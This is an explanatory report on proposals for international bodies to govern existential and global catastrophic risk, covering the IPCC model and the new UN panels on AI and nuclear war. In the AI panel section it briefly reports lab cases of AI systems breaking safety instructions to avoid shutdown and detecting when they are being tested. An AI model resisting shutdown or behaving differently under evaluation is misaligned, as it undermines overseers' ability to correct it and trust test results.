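# Proposals for International Bodies on Existential and Global Catastrophic Risk

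## What counts as a global catastrophe and who is responsible for it now

Climate change, nuclear weapons and epidemics each have international bodies that deal with them, but none is responsible for extreme risk as a whole, meaning the dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. Over roughly the past decade, researchers, foundations and some United Nations officials have proposed ways to change this. The proposals include a scientific panel that would report to governments, a UN office or envoy, new treaties and, in a few cases, institutions whose decisions would bind every state. The people who study these dangers have not agreed on which ones such a body should cover.

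### Definitions and thresholds

A global catastrophic risk most commonly means a risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster can therefore be existential even if some people survive. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) gives the example of survivors who could never rebuild society. Most writers treat existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks, though *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some use the two terms as synonyms.

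A tenth of humanity is a very high threshold. The Black Death killed about 13% and the Second World War about 3%. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, gives a highest estimate of 5.4% for the 1918 influenza. Its figures for Covid-19 are 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, and the larger figure is about 0.25% of humanity. It also says the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which is almost certainly a mistake, since historians' estimates for Europe alone range from about 30% to 60%. The Global Priorities Project found no event in the last few thousand years that had killed more than 20% of humanity.

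*Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the one-tenth threshold alongside an older proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, for whom ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would be enough. In 2022, a group of climate researchers under Luke Kemp proposed a higher threshold, the loss of a quarter of humanity plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a term for catastrophes without historical precedent. Sundaram and Mani call the ten-million and one-tenth figures arbitrary, and it is hard to disagree. Biosecurity researchers have tried defining the term without a number, so that a biological catastrophe is global when it exceeds the combined ability of governments and the private sector to control it.

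The choice of definition determines what a body would cover. If its mandate began at ten million deaths, it would cover events such as the Second World War, the 1918 influenza and, on the higher estimates, Covid-19, so much of its work would overlap with that of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Security Council. If the threshold were a tenth of humanity, the Black Death would be the only event in the well-documented past to qualify, and none would qualify at a quarter. A body for existential risk alone would have no past cases to learn from, and it would largely exclude some familiar hazards (events or processes that could directly cause a catastrophe). The Global Priorities Project thought the most likely levels of global warming were very unlikely to cause extinction, so such a body would cover only extreme climate change. According to Sundaram and Mani, Ó hÉigeartaigh rates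 the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low.

The term "existential" is also disputed. When Bostrom introduced it in 2002, one of his categories was a future in which people live on but never develop into a form of "posthumanity". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant definition measures lost value instead of extinction, and does so using utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, reports in *Global existential risks* (2023) that scepticism is growing about the concept's philosophical foundations and the motives of some of its best-known supporters, even as the subject reaches the UN's agenda. The UN's 193 member states would probably find it easier to accept a mandate written in terms of deaths than one written in terms of lost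 potential.

### Four kinds of work

An international body can assess published research and report its overall findings to governments, as the UN's climate panel does. It can coordinate states and agencies so that they share data, plan together and respond together. It can set rules. It can also verify and enforce compliance, using inspections or data to check that states do what they agreed to do and penalizing those that do not. A 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos divided proposals for international AI institutions more finely, into seven models that include joint research, emergency response and the sharing of benefits.

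In practice, a body can do some of these kinds of work without the others, as the WHO did in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its legally binding International Health Regulations oblige states to report outbreaks that might spread across borders, and let its director-general declare an international emergency. The "temporary recommendations" that follow a declaration are not binding. Sundaram and Mani cite a review in which public health experts concluded that many countries had applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough, or deliberately ignored them. The WHO could assess and coordinate, and it had rules, but nobody had the job of enforcing them. When the pandemic came, governments closed borders and schools more or less independently of one another.

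### Legal forms and who must agree to them

Most proposals fit one of four legal forms, and each needs the consent of different people.

| Form | Who must agree | Hold over states | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in the UN Secretariat | The Secretary-General, plus the General Assembly for regular funding | None; it advises and coordinates | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction |
| Envoy | The Secretary-General, sometimes at the request of member states | None beyond persuasion | Special envoys on climate |
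| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | A majority of states voting, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the question as important | Recommendations only | Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space |
| Treaty body | Each state that is to be bound, by ratifying the treaty | Whatever the treaty grants, over its members only | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

The international bodies that are quickest to create have the least power. A Secretary-General can quickly appoint an envoy if donors will pay, but a successor can let the post lapse just as easily. An office lasts longer, but it depends on the UN budget, which needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly. An Assembly resolution can create a body even if powerful states object, because no state has a veto there, but the resolution generally does not bind states as a treaty does. A treaty can impose binding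 duties and provide for inspectors to check compliance, but any state that dislikes the terms can stay out.

The Security Council is the exception because nine of its fifteen members can impose duties on every UN member, provided that none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. The Council did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution also set up a committee to follow the results.

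A treaty does not guarantee a strong institution. Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. In 2019, the chemical weapons treaty had an organisation with a budget of around €70 million and about 500 staff, including inspectors, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no inspectors.

### The gaps in 2019, and since

Those staffing figures come from *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), the most thorough attempt so far to find out who is responsible for which catastrophic risks. Rhodes and Kemp, then both at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote it in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, and its findings describe that year. It covers eight categories: AI, asteroids, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet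 by reflecting sunlight), nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, and unknown risks. For each, it maps the "regime complex", meaning all the institutions that address the same problem, including expert networks and campaign groups as well as treaties and UN agencies, and describes what they cover and what they leave out. It does the same for two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse.

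The hazards differed greatly in how they were governed. Biological threats had broad coverage, with separate agencies for human, animal and plant health and a treaty against weapons, but these bodies and the treaty could do too little. States tried to negotiate a verification system for the treaty and failed in the early 2000s. When the report appeared, months before Covid-19, few countries could contain a serious outbreak. During the H1N1 influenza of 2009, governments had put their own populations ahead of an effective global response.

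States amended the health regulations in 2024, and in May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement left the terms for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them to a later annex. Sundaram and Mani found in 2025 that the biological weapons treaty still had no verification system. They also describe how, in 2022, Russia became the first state to use the treaty's complaint procedure, to pursue its accusations against Ukraine and the United States. The complaint went to the Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, and the Council rejected a proposed investigation, largely for lack of evidence.

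Super-volcanic eruptions had almost no international governance. Rhodes and Kemp found no global organisation with a mandate to manage volcanic risk and no standard international system of alert levels. Observatories and universities monitored volcanoes through voluntary networks, and one of the main databases let contributors withhold new data for two years. The UN has dedicated warning and planning groups for asteroids, which seems odd because super-eruptions are more frequent. By the figures Rhodes and Kemp use, a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand.

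Their entry on AI is now the most out of date. In 2019 they wrote that the development of advanced general AI was "ungoverned" under international law, with companies and expert groups filling the gap. They cited a survey of 45 projects to build such systems, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research. "Ungoverned" is too strong today, because the UN has a scientific panel on AI and several governments and international organisations have also taken steps. However, *Solutions for frontier AI safety* surveys these efforts and judges them insufficient, especially for the extreme risks of the most capable models.

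Climate change and nuclear weapons were covered by the most international law, but it did not cover the worst cases. The climate treaties had no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, and the nuclear treaties contained little about feeding people after a war. Nuclear law has since weakened, because New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

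Rhodes and Kemp found "no central body empowered to coordinate responses" to such risks, or to foresee them. The absence matters most after a disaster has begun. The specialised arrangements for asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war deal with monitoring or prevention, and they leave the aftermath to the general disaster relief system, which was not designed for that role. The aftermath could be much the same in all three cases, with a darkened sky and failed harvests, but the UN's disaster office and the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement that guides its work, concentrate on natural disasters of ordinary size.

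The mapping rests on the judgement of two experts, Rhodes and Kemp, who aimed to be representative rather than exhaustive. They provided no scale that another team could use to check the size of each gap, and they could not assess how much intelligence agencies share warnings. But the broad result held in 2025, when Sundaram and Mani found that governance still addresses each hazard separately and that it is "almost impossible" to identify with certainty who would have responsibility for a global catastrophe.

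In practice the duty falls on national governments, and many have not taken it up. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, looked mainly at New Zealand and found that its disaster resilience strategy did not mention such risks. They observed that Britain's public risk register listed nuclear attack but left out nuclear winter. They also found that many threats that cut across departments had no accountable person or organisation.

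A new institution would not necessarily fill the gaps. States negotiated over inspectors for biological weapons but failed to agree on them, and a push for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. Where a gap exists because states refused to fill it, a new body with the same member states may meet the same refusal. The case for a central body is stronger for matters that no existing regime has ever been assigned to consider, such as the aftermath that several hazards have in common.

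### Counting mentions in UN documents

Boyd and Wilson (2020) provide a second, often-cited piece of evidence for the gap in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*. They searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online document archive, for discussion of existential risks and found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. They found little on existential risk as a category. They took these results as a sign of inadequate attention and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-volcanoes.

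The count measures only word use, so a low number of mentions is poor evidence of low effort. Work under the UN climate convention has gone on since 1992, and a document can discuss dangerous warming at length without calling it existential. Documents on nuclear war also had decades longer to accumulate. Searches of this kind are also unreliable. Sundaram and Mani warn that "existential risk" often means a threat to some industry, and their search for the phrase returned 455 documents in one academic database and 244 in another. With only 97 mentions, a modest change of search terms could shift the percentages considerably.

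The scarcity of references to the category itself is harder to explain away. An organisation that treated extreme risk as one problem would need a name for it, which would appear in its documents. The count agrees with what Rhodes and Kemp found by other means. It also predates 2021, when the Secretary-General took up existential risk in a major report. But *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* makes clear that the new institutions in that report were only proposals to member states.

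In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants from the UN, the European Commission, the British government and the US Congress, along with people from civil society and business. Scepticism was one of the four main themes they identified, but they still concluded that the interviews support treating the governance of catastrophic risk as a single challenge. Their interviewees all worked on emerging technologies, where new dangers tend to fall outside existing mandates. Officials who work on earthquakes or arms control might well have answered differently.

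## The climate panel that most proposals copy

People who propose a scientific panel on extreme risk usually model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the backers of a single panel for all catastrophic risks have also borrowed most of its name. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. Its authors assess published research, and the panel does none of its own. They may describe the consequences of a policy but may not recommend one.

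### How the panel works

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of the climate (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and ways to cut emissions (Working Group III). Each group writes one long report per assessment cycle, which lasts five to seven years, and a synthesis report then draws the three together. Governments elect the scientists who lead the cycle. They also agree on each report's outline, schedule and budget.

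Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the scientists who lead each working group choose among them. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), an author team should reflect the range of scientific views and include at least one, and normally two or more, people from developing countries. The panel does not pay its authors. For the 2013 report on physical science, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 people who contributed smaller pieces.

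A draft goes through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first version, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

Governments then meet to endorse the report. They go through the summary line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on every sentence. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the report's writers and its users. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole without debating the wording. Authors may then have to change a chapter to keep it consistent with the approved summary. Critics find this order suspicious, although the authors must first agree that the summary matches the science.

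Under the IPCC's principles, governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail to agree on a report, the dissenters can have their views explained and recorded. If they fail to agree on procedure, the WMO's general regulations apply, which provide for votes. No country has a formal veto, but governments nearly always keep talking until nobody objects, so a few determined countries can hold up almost anything.

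The panel's trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, spends only roughly ten million Swiss francs a year. That figure leaves out the largest cost, the time of hundreds of scientists whose universities and institutes keep paying their salaries. A panel on a subject with fewer established researchers, or with most of its experts in private companies, might not get the same free labour.

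### One sentence from draft to approval

The opening statement of the 2021 summary on physical science shows how approval works. The panel admits only one media outlet to its approval sessions, Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) describes the exchanges country by country. About 300 delegates spent eleven meeting days on the summary, all online because of Covid-19.

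The scientists' draft began with "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg proposed the stronger wording "observed warming of the climate system is unequivocally caused by human influence". France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Jamaica and several others supported the change, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. The scientists returned with "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate system".

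Further talks led to a compromise that replaced "the climate system" with "the atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts for which the authors considered the human role beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that confidence differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French climate scientist who co-chaired the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia then accepted the compromise with a small editorial change. The published sentence reads: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

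In this case, the governments approved a firmer and more precise sentence than the scientists had proposed. Other passages became weaker. A paragraph on the lowest-emission scenario described carbon dioxide emissions falling from the 2020s and reaching net zero around 2050. China, Saudi Arabia and India called this policy prescription and asked to delete it. Most other delegates wanted to keep it, and it ended up in a footnote. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* argues that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia also weakened the 2023 synthesis summary.

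Individual cases can support either view of the process. Mach, Freeman and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of summaries before and after governments revised them, and found that the text generally grew, by at least 17%. So deletion is not the usual outcome, although a longer summary can also be vaguer. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) adds that the report's authors judge whether each change fits the underlying report, which limits what governments can do but does not always stop a sentence from becoming ambiguous or being removed.

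Hughes also gives a reason to keep the procedure despite its faults. In the fifth and sixth cycles, 60% of the scientists who drafted the summaries came from 14 countries, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied about a third. For many developing countries, the approval session is the best chance to challenge how those scientists have framed the problem.

### What the panel has and has not achieved

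The panel's main achievement is a shared factual basis for climate negotiations. A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dispute its findings a few months later at a climate summit. Hughes traces several cases in which negotiators took up the panel's work. A table in the 2007 report, which proposed how rich and poor countries might divide emission cuts, became a subject of negotiation in Bali that year, although governments rejected the approach. Few scientists had studied a limit of 1.5°C before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement of 2015 and invited the panel to report on it. The panel's 2018 report then helped to make 1.5°C a standard reference point for researchers and negotiators. Hughes stresses that negotiators also influenced the science by deciding what scientists would assess.

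Emissions have not fallen on the scale the reports called for. At the 2021 session, the head of the UN climate convention urged governments to plan for a 45% cut by 2030. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the panel published its first report. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), in 2024 the world was about 1.55°C warmer than before industrialisation, and the latest national pledges were still too weak to meet the Paris goals.

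The fair test of an assessment body is whether its findings are accurate and whether governments use them, and the IPCC has done well on both counts. The rise in emissions doesn't show that its assessments failed, because governments asked the panel to establish what is known and barred it from telling them what to do. Whether they close coal plants depends on costs, voters and what other countries do, and a more accurate report changes none of these very much. Nor can anyone observe how high emissions would be without the panel. Still, the rise is a reason to doubt that a similar panel would reduce nuclear or biological risk by itself.

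The panel's 2007 report wrongly claimed, based on poor sources, that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In 2010, after an outcry, the panel invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. The panel later adopted a formal protocol for correcting errors.

### Does it understate the worst outcomes?

The glacier error exaggerated a danger, but people who study catastrophic risk more often complain that the panel plays dangers down. Sea-level rise is the usual example. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because its authors thought the published research could not support a number. Their caution was scientifically defensible, but a coastal planner who read only the range would have missed the most dangerous part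 of the problem.

The best evidence of how much attention the panel pays to high warming comes from text mining, which uses software to count words in large collections of text. In *Betting on the best case*, Florian Jehn and colleagues (2021) compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how likely that level is. They found that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its probability would justify. In a 2022 study, they found that the reports had shifted over time towards warming of 2°C and below. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote both studies, also led the group of climate researchers that proposed the higher threshold for a global catastrophe. That group attributed the focus on lower warming to international temperature targets, a culture in which scientists fear seeming alarmist, and the panel's consensus procedure.

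The counts can miss discussions of severe warming, because authors often refer to it by the name of an emissions scenario without stating a temperature. The shift towards 1.5°C also partly reflects what governments asked for after the Paris Agreement. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. Impacts should get worse as warming increases, so one would expect a risk assessment to devote extra space to the upper end of the temperature range.

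When governments met in 2022 to approve the summary on impacts, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that they wanted to convey urgency without suggesting that the situation was hopeless. At the 2023 session, an observer from the Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) asked the authors to expand a sentence on what would probably happen after 2100, to help governments prepare. The authors replied that an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic current system could happen now or after 2100.

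The panel's defenders can point to its 2021 summary. When Saudi Arabia questioned whether a low-confidence finding about tropical cyclones belonged in it, Masson-Delmotte answered that the panel had included such findings before when they might matter for policy. The summary warned that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It also said that ice-sheet collapse and warming well above the expected range belong in any risk assessment.

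The panel therefore reports extreme outcomes but gives them less space than their consequences warrant. Much of this imbalance starts in the research literature, where scientists have written far more about 2°C of warming than about 4°C. Line-by-line approval is probably not the main reason, because the imbalance also appears in the full reports, whose wording governments do not debate. A panel that only assesses published work will have the same gaps as that work, and this would matter more for a hazard such as a super-volcanic eruption, on which far less has been published.

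### The seventh assessment

Kemp's group proposed a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change, which could have grown out of an existing proposal for one on tipping points. But in January 2024 governments limited the IPCC's seventh assessment cycle to a single special report, the one on cities that they had promised in 2016.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) covers the session in Hangzhou, China, at which governments agreed the outlines of the three main reports. Working Group I's outline includes a chapter on catastrophic risk, covering abrupt changes, tipping points and events of low likelihood but high impact. The subject was less prominent in the sixth cycle, when authors spread it over several chapters. But the new chapter is about the Earth system, so it will deal with whether an ice sheet or an ocean current could collapse, and much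 less with the famines or wars that might follow.

In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in under three years to agree on a timetable for the reports. They disagree about whether all three should be ready before the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, ends in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want to meet that date. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that haste would harm scientific rigour and make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

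*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after Addis Ababa. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028, so the timing of its chapter on abrupt change is not really in dispute. The options differ on the reports about impacts and emission cuts, which might appear in the second half of 2028 or as late as July 2029.

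The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries thought certain spending plans favoured one timetable. The secretariat may not spend the money it has without an approved budget, so the panel faced a partial shutdown at the end of the year. Governments met again online in the first week of December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to join, after more than thirty had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections.

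Governments put off the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief had noted in October Skea's warning that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. The countries that wanted a slower schedule have therefore probably got one without persuading the others or winning a vote. The United States, long one of the panel's largest donors, had announced in January 2026 that it would leave. Consensus gives the panel's findings their authority, but requiring it for schedules and budgets as well lets a minority delay findings that it could not have changed.

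### The biodiversity panel

In 2012 governments created a similar body for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Like the climate panel, it relies on unpaid authors and voluntary contributions, and its members approve each summary line by line. Its founders changed the design in three main ways. They gave scientific oversight to a separate panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region. They told IPBES to draw on indigenous and local knowledge as well as published science. They also gave it duties beyond assessment, such as training researchers in poorer countries and helping governments use its findings.

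IPBES assesses subjects such as pollinators, land degradation and invasive species separately, so it can take up a neglected topic without waiting for the next full cycle. Its best-known finding, from 2019, is that about a million species face extinction. A year later, the UN reported that the world had not fully met any of the twenty biodiversity targets governments had set for 2020.

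## The UN's new scientific panels on AI and on nuclear war

Since the end of 2024 the UN General Assembly has created two scientific panels, one on the effects of nuclear war and one on artificial intelligence. Their reports, unlike the climate panel's summaries, do not need governments' approval. The panels are the best recent evidence of what member states are willing to set up. The table gives their terms, which come mainly from two General Assembly resolutions, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) and *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

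| | Panel on the effects of nuclear war | Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 24 December 2024, resolution 79/238 | 26 August 2025, resolution 79/325 |
| Vote | 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions | Adopted without a vote |
| Members | 21 volunteers | 40, for three-year terms |
| Who appoints them | The Secretary-General | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Task | One report on the consequences of a nuclear war | A yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
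| New research | May commission studies and modelling | Assesses existing research |
| Money | UN support and voluntary contributions, with no fixed budget | UN support and voluntary contributions, with no fixed budget |
| Reports due | 2027 | Preliminary report July 2026, first full report 2027 |

### Who sits on the AI panel

Member states agreed in principle to an AI panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology. The resolution that followed allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer and excludes UN staff. Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them before Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 to the General Assembly.

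In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the appointments, although no state had asked for one on the resolution itself. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate, in which the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". An Associated Press story in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that the delegate also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

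The panel can only publish reports, so no country cedes authority over AI to it. The Americans' other complaint, that the selection was not transparent, is more reasonable. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a state could not vote against a single nominee. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. The members include two American and two Chinese experts. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

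The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. The secretariat belongs to the UN's digital technology office. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

### What the first report found

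The members first met in March 2026 and published their findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Their central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Tests have become less informative because systems score almost perfectly on many of them, may have memorised the answers, and can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the results that governments see.

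The panel also reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but few include a measure of whether they work. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late.

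Extreme risk takes up a small part of the report, which also covers schools, farming, jobs, minority languages and the safety of children. The members warn in their summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their examples of malicious use, which range from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology, differ enormously in how many people they could kill. The members do not define a catastrophe, estimate the probability of one or discuss human extinction.

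The panel's members are more specific about loss of control, writing that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control even harder. The members are more cautious about biological weapons. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and release a bioengineered agent, but the panel lists the extent of the danger among the questions it cannot yet answer.

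Bengio went further than the report when he presented it. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The report's own sentence about guarantees concerns only whether AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) will violate their instructions. Both statements are defensible, but a government cannot tell from either how likely a catastrophe is.

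### How the members handled disagreement

The panel describes its job as recording disagreement among scientists as well as consensus. It does this best in economics, where it reports forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and output that range from under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites an American study that found employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect.

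The report does not set out the sceptics' case on loss of control, a subject that sharply divides AI researchers. This is a serious omission in an assessment meant for governments that will hear that case from others. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, but the report does not identify which points members disputed or how many members disputed them.

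At the February vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. The report's account of its process mentions a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but does not explain how the members settled disputes.

The panel's members were also clearly in a hurry. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, without naming a country. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and counts from 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "not unilateral", where they must have meant "not unanimous". These mistakes are small, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them, and the panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication.

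### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The same resolution created a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which the panel presents its report. The first, a two-day meeting in Geneva, was scheduled to open on 6 July 2026, five days after the report came out. Governments had no decisions to make there. Under the resolution, they discuss the panel's findings with companies, academics and campaigners. The two co-chairs, who for the first meeting were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then write a summary, which commits nobody because governments do not negotiate its wording.

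Any negotiation comes later. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". These would inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Before the Geneva meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) quoted Ressa asking of the UN, "will its Member States move?"

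Many of those states care more about access to AI than about catastrophe. The resolution assigns seven topics to the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, open-source software, and shortages of skills and computing power. At the February vote, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, stressed their fair inclusion in AI governance. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said before the meeting that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. Because the panel depends on these countries' votes, it has good reason to cover much more than extreme risk.

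### The question for the nuclear war panel

The nuclear panel has a narrower subject. It must examine what a nuclear war would do to people and the environment, from the area around the explosions to the whole planet, over the following days, weeks and decades. This includes radiation and changes in the climate, and their effects on health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. Unlike the climate panel, it can also commission studies and modelling if funding is available. For example, it can request an estimate of the famine that would follow a particular war if nobody has published one.

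The UN's last study of this kind dates from 1988. The *Statement in support of the scientific study* (2024) by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, lists what has changed since. Researchers have published many technical papers that nobody has reviewed together, and their computer models are much more powerful. Weapons have become more accurate, some have lower yields, and regional wars have become more likely. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the world's population has grown by half and that countries depend on each other far more.

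The most important uncertainty is how severe a nuclear winter would be. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. The severity depends on how much would burn and how high the soot would rise, and researchers still disagree about both. It is therefore unclear whether a war that killed tens of millions of people directly would go on to kill a tenth of humanity.

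### Why some nuclear-armed states objected

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel on nuclear war. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states voted for it on 1 November 2024, and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that China voted in favour and that the other five nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. It also mentions reports that France and Britain lobbied other NATO members. Many other disarmament forums require consensus, but the committee decides by majority, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* points out, so the opponents could not block the proposal.

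Riley, Britain's ambassador for disarmament, explained the country's vote in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. Riley argued that states had recognised the horror of nuclear war since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and that a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence". Riley also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and hoped that voluntary contributions would cover its cost.

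The claim about evidence is hard to accept. The resolution allows the panel to commission new modelling, and the first research on nuclear winter appeared in the early 1980s, well after the 1968 treaty. A government deciding how much food to store needs numerical estimates as well as the general knowledge that nuclear war would be terrible. Britain's argument that a report would not by itself bring disarmament closer is stronger.

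The resolution's wording may also have put off states that rely on nuclear deterrence. It calls on all states to renew their commitment to nuclear disarmament and describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. A government could want the scientific study and still be reluctant to vote for that language. However, Riley did not give this as a reason, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, saw no good reason to refuse. Grego also criticised the American abstention in the group's *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024).

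### The nuclear panel's progress

Guterres appointed the members in July 2025, almost seven months after the resolution. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists members including climate modellers, doctors, a supply-chain expert and Masao Tomonaga, a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. One member works at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and another at its Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The members' listed affiliations include universities or national laboratories in only three of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, China and Britain.

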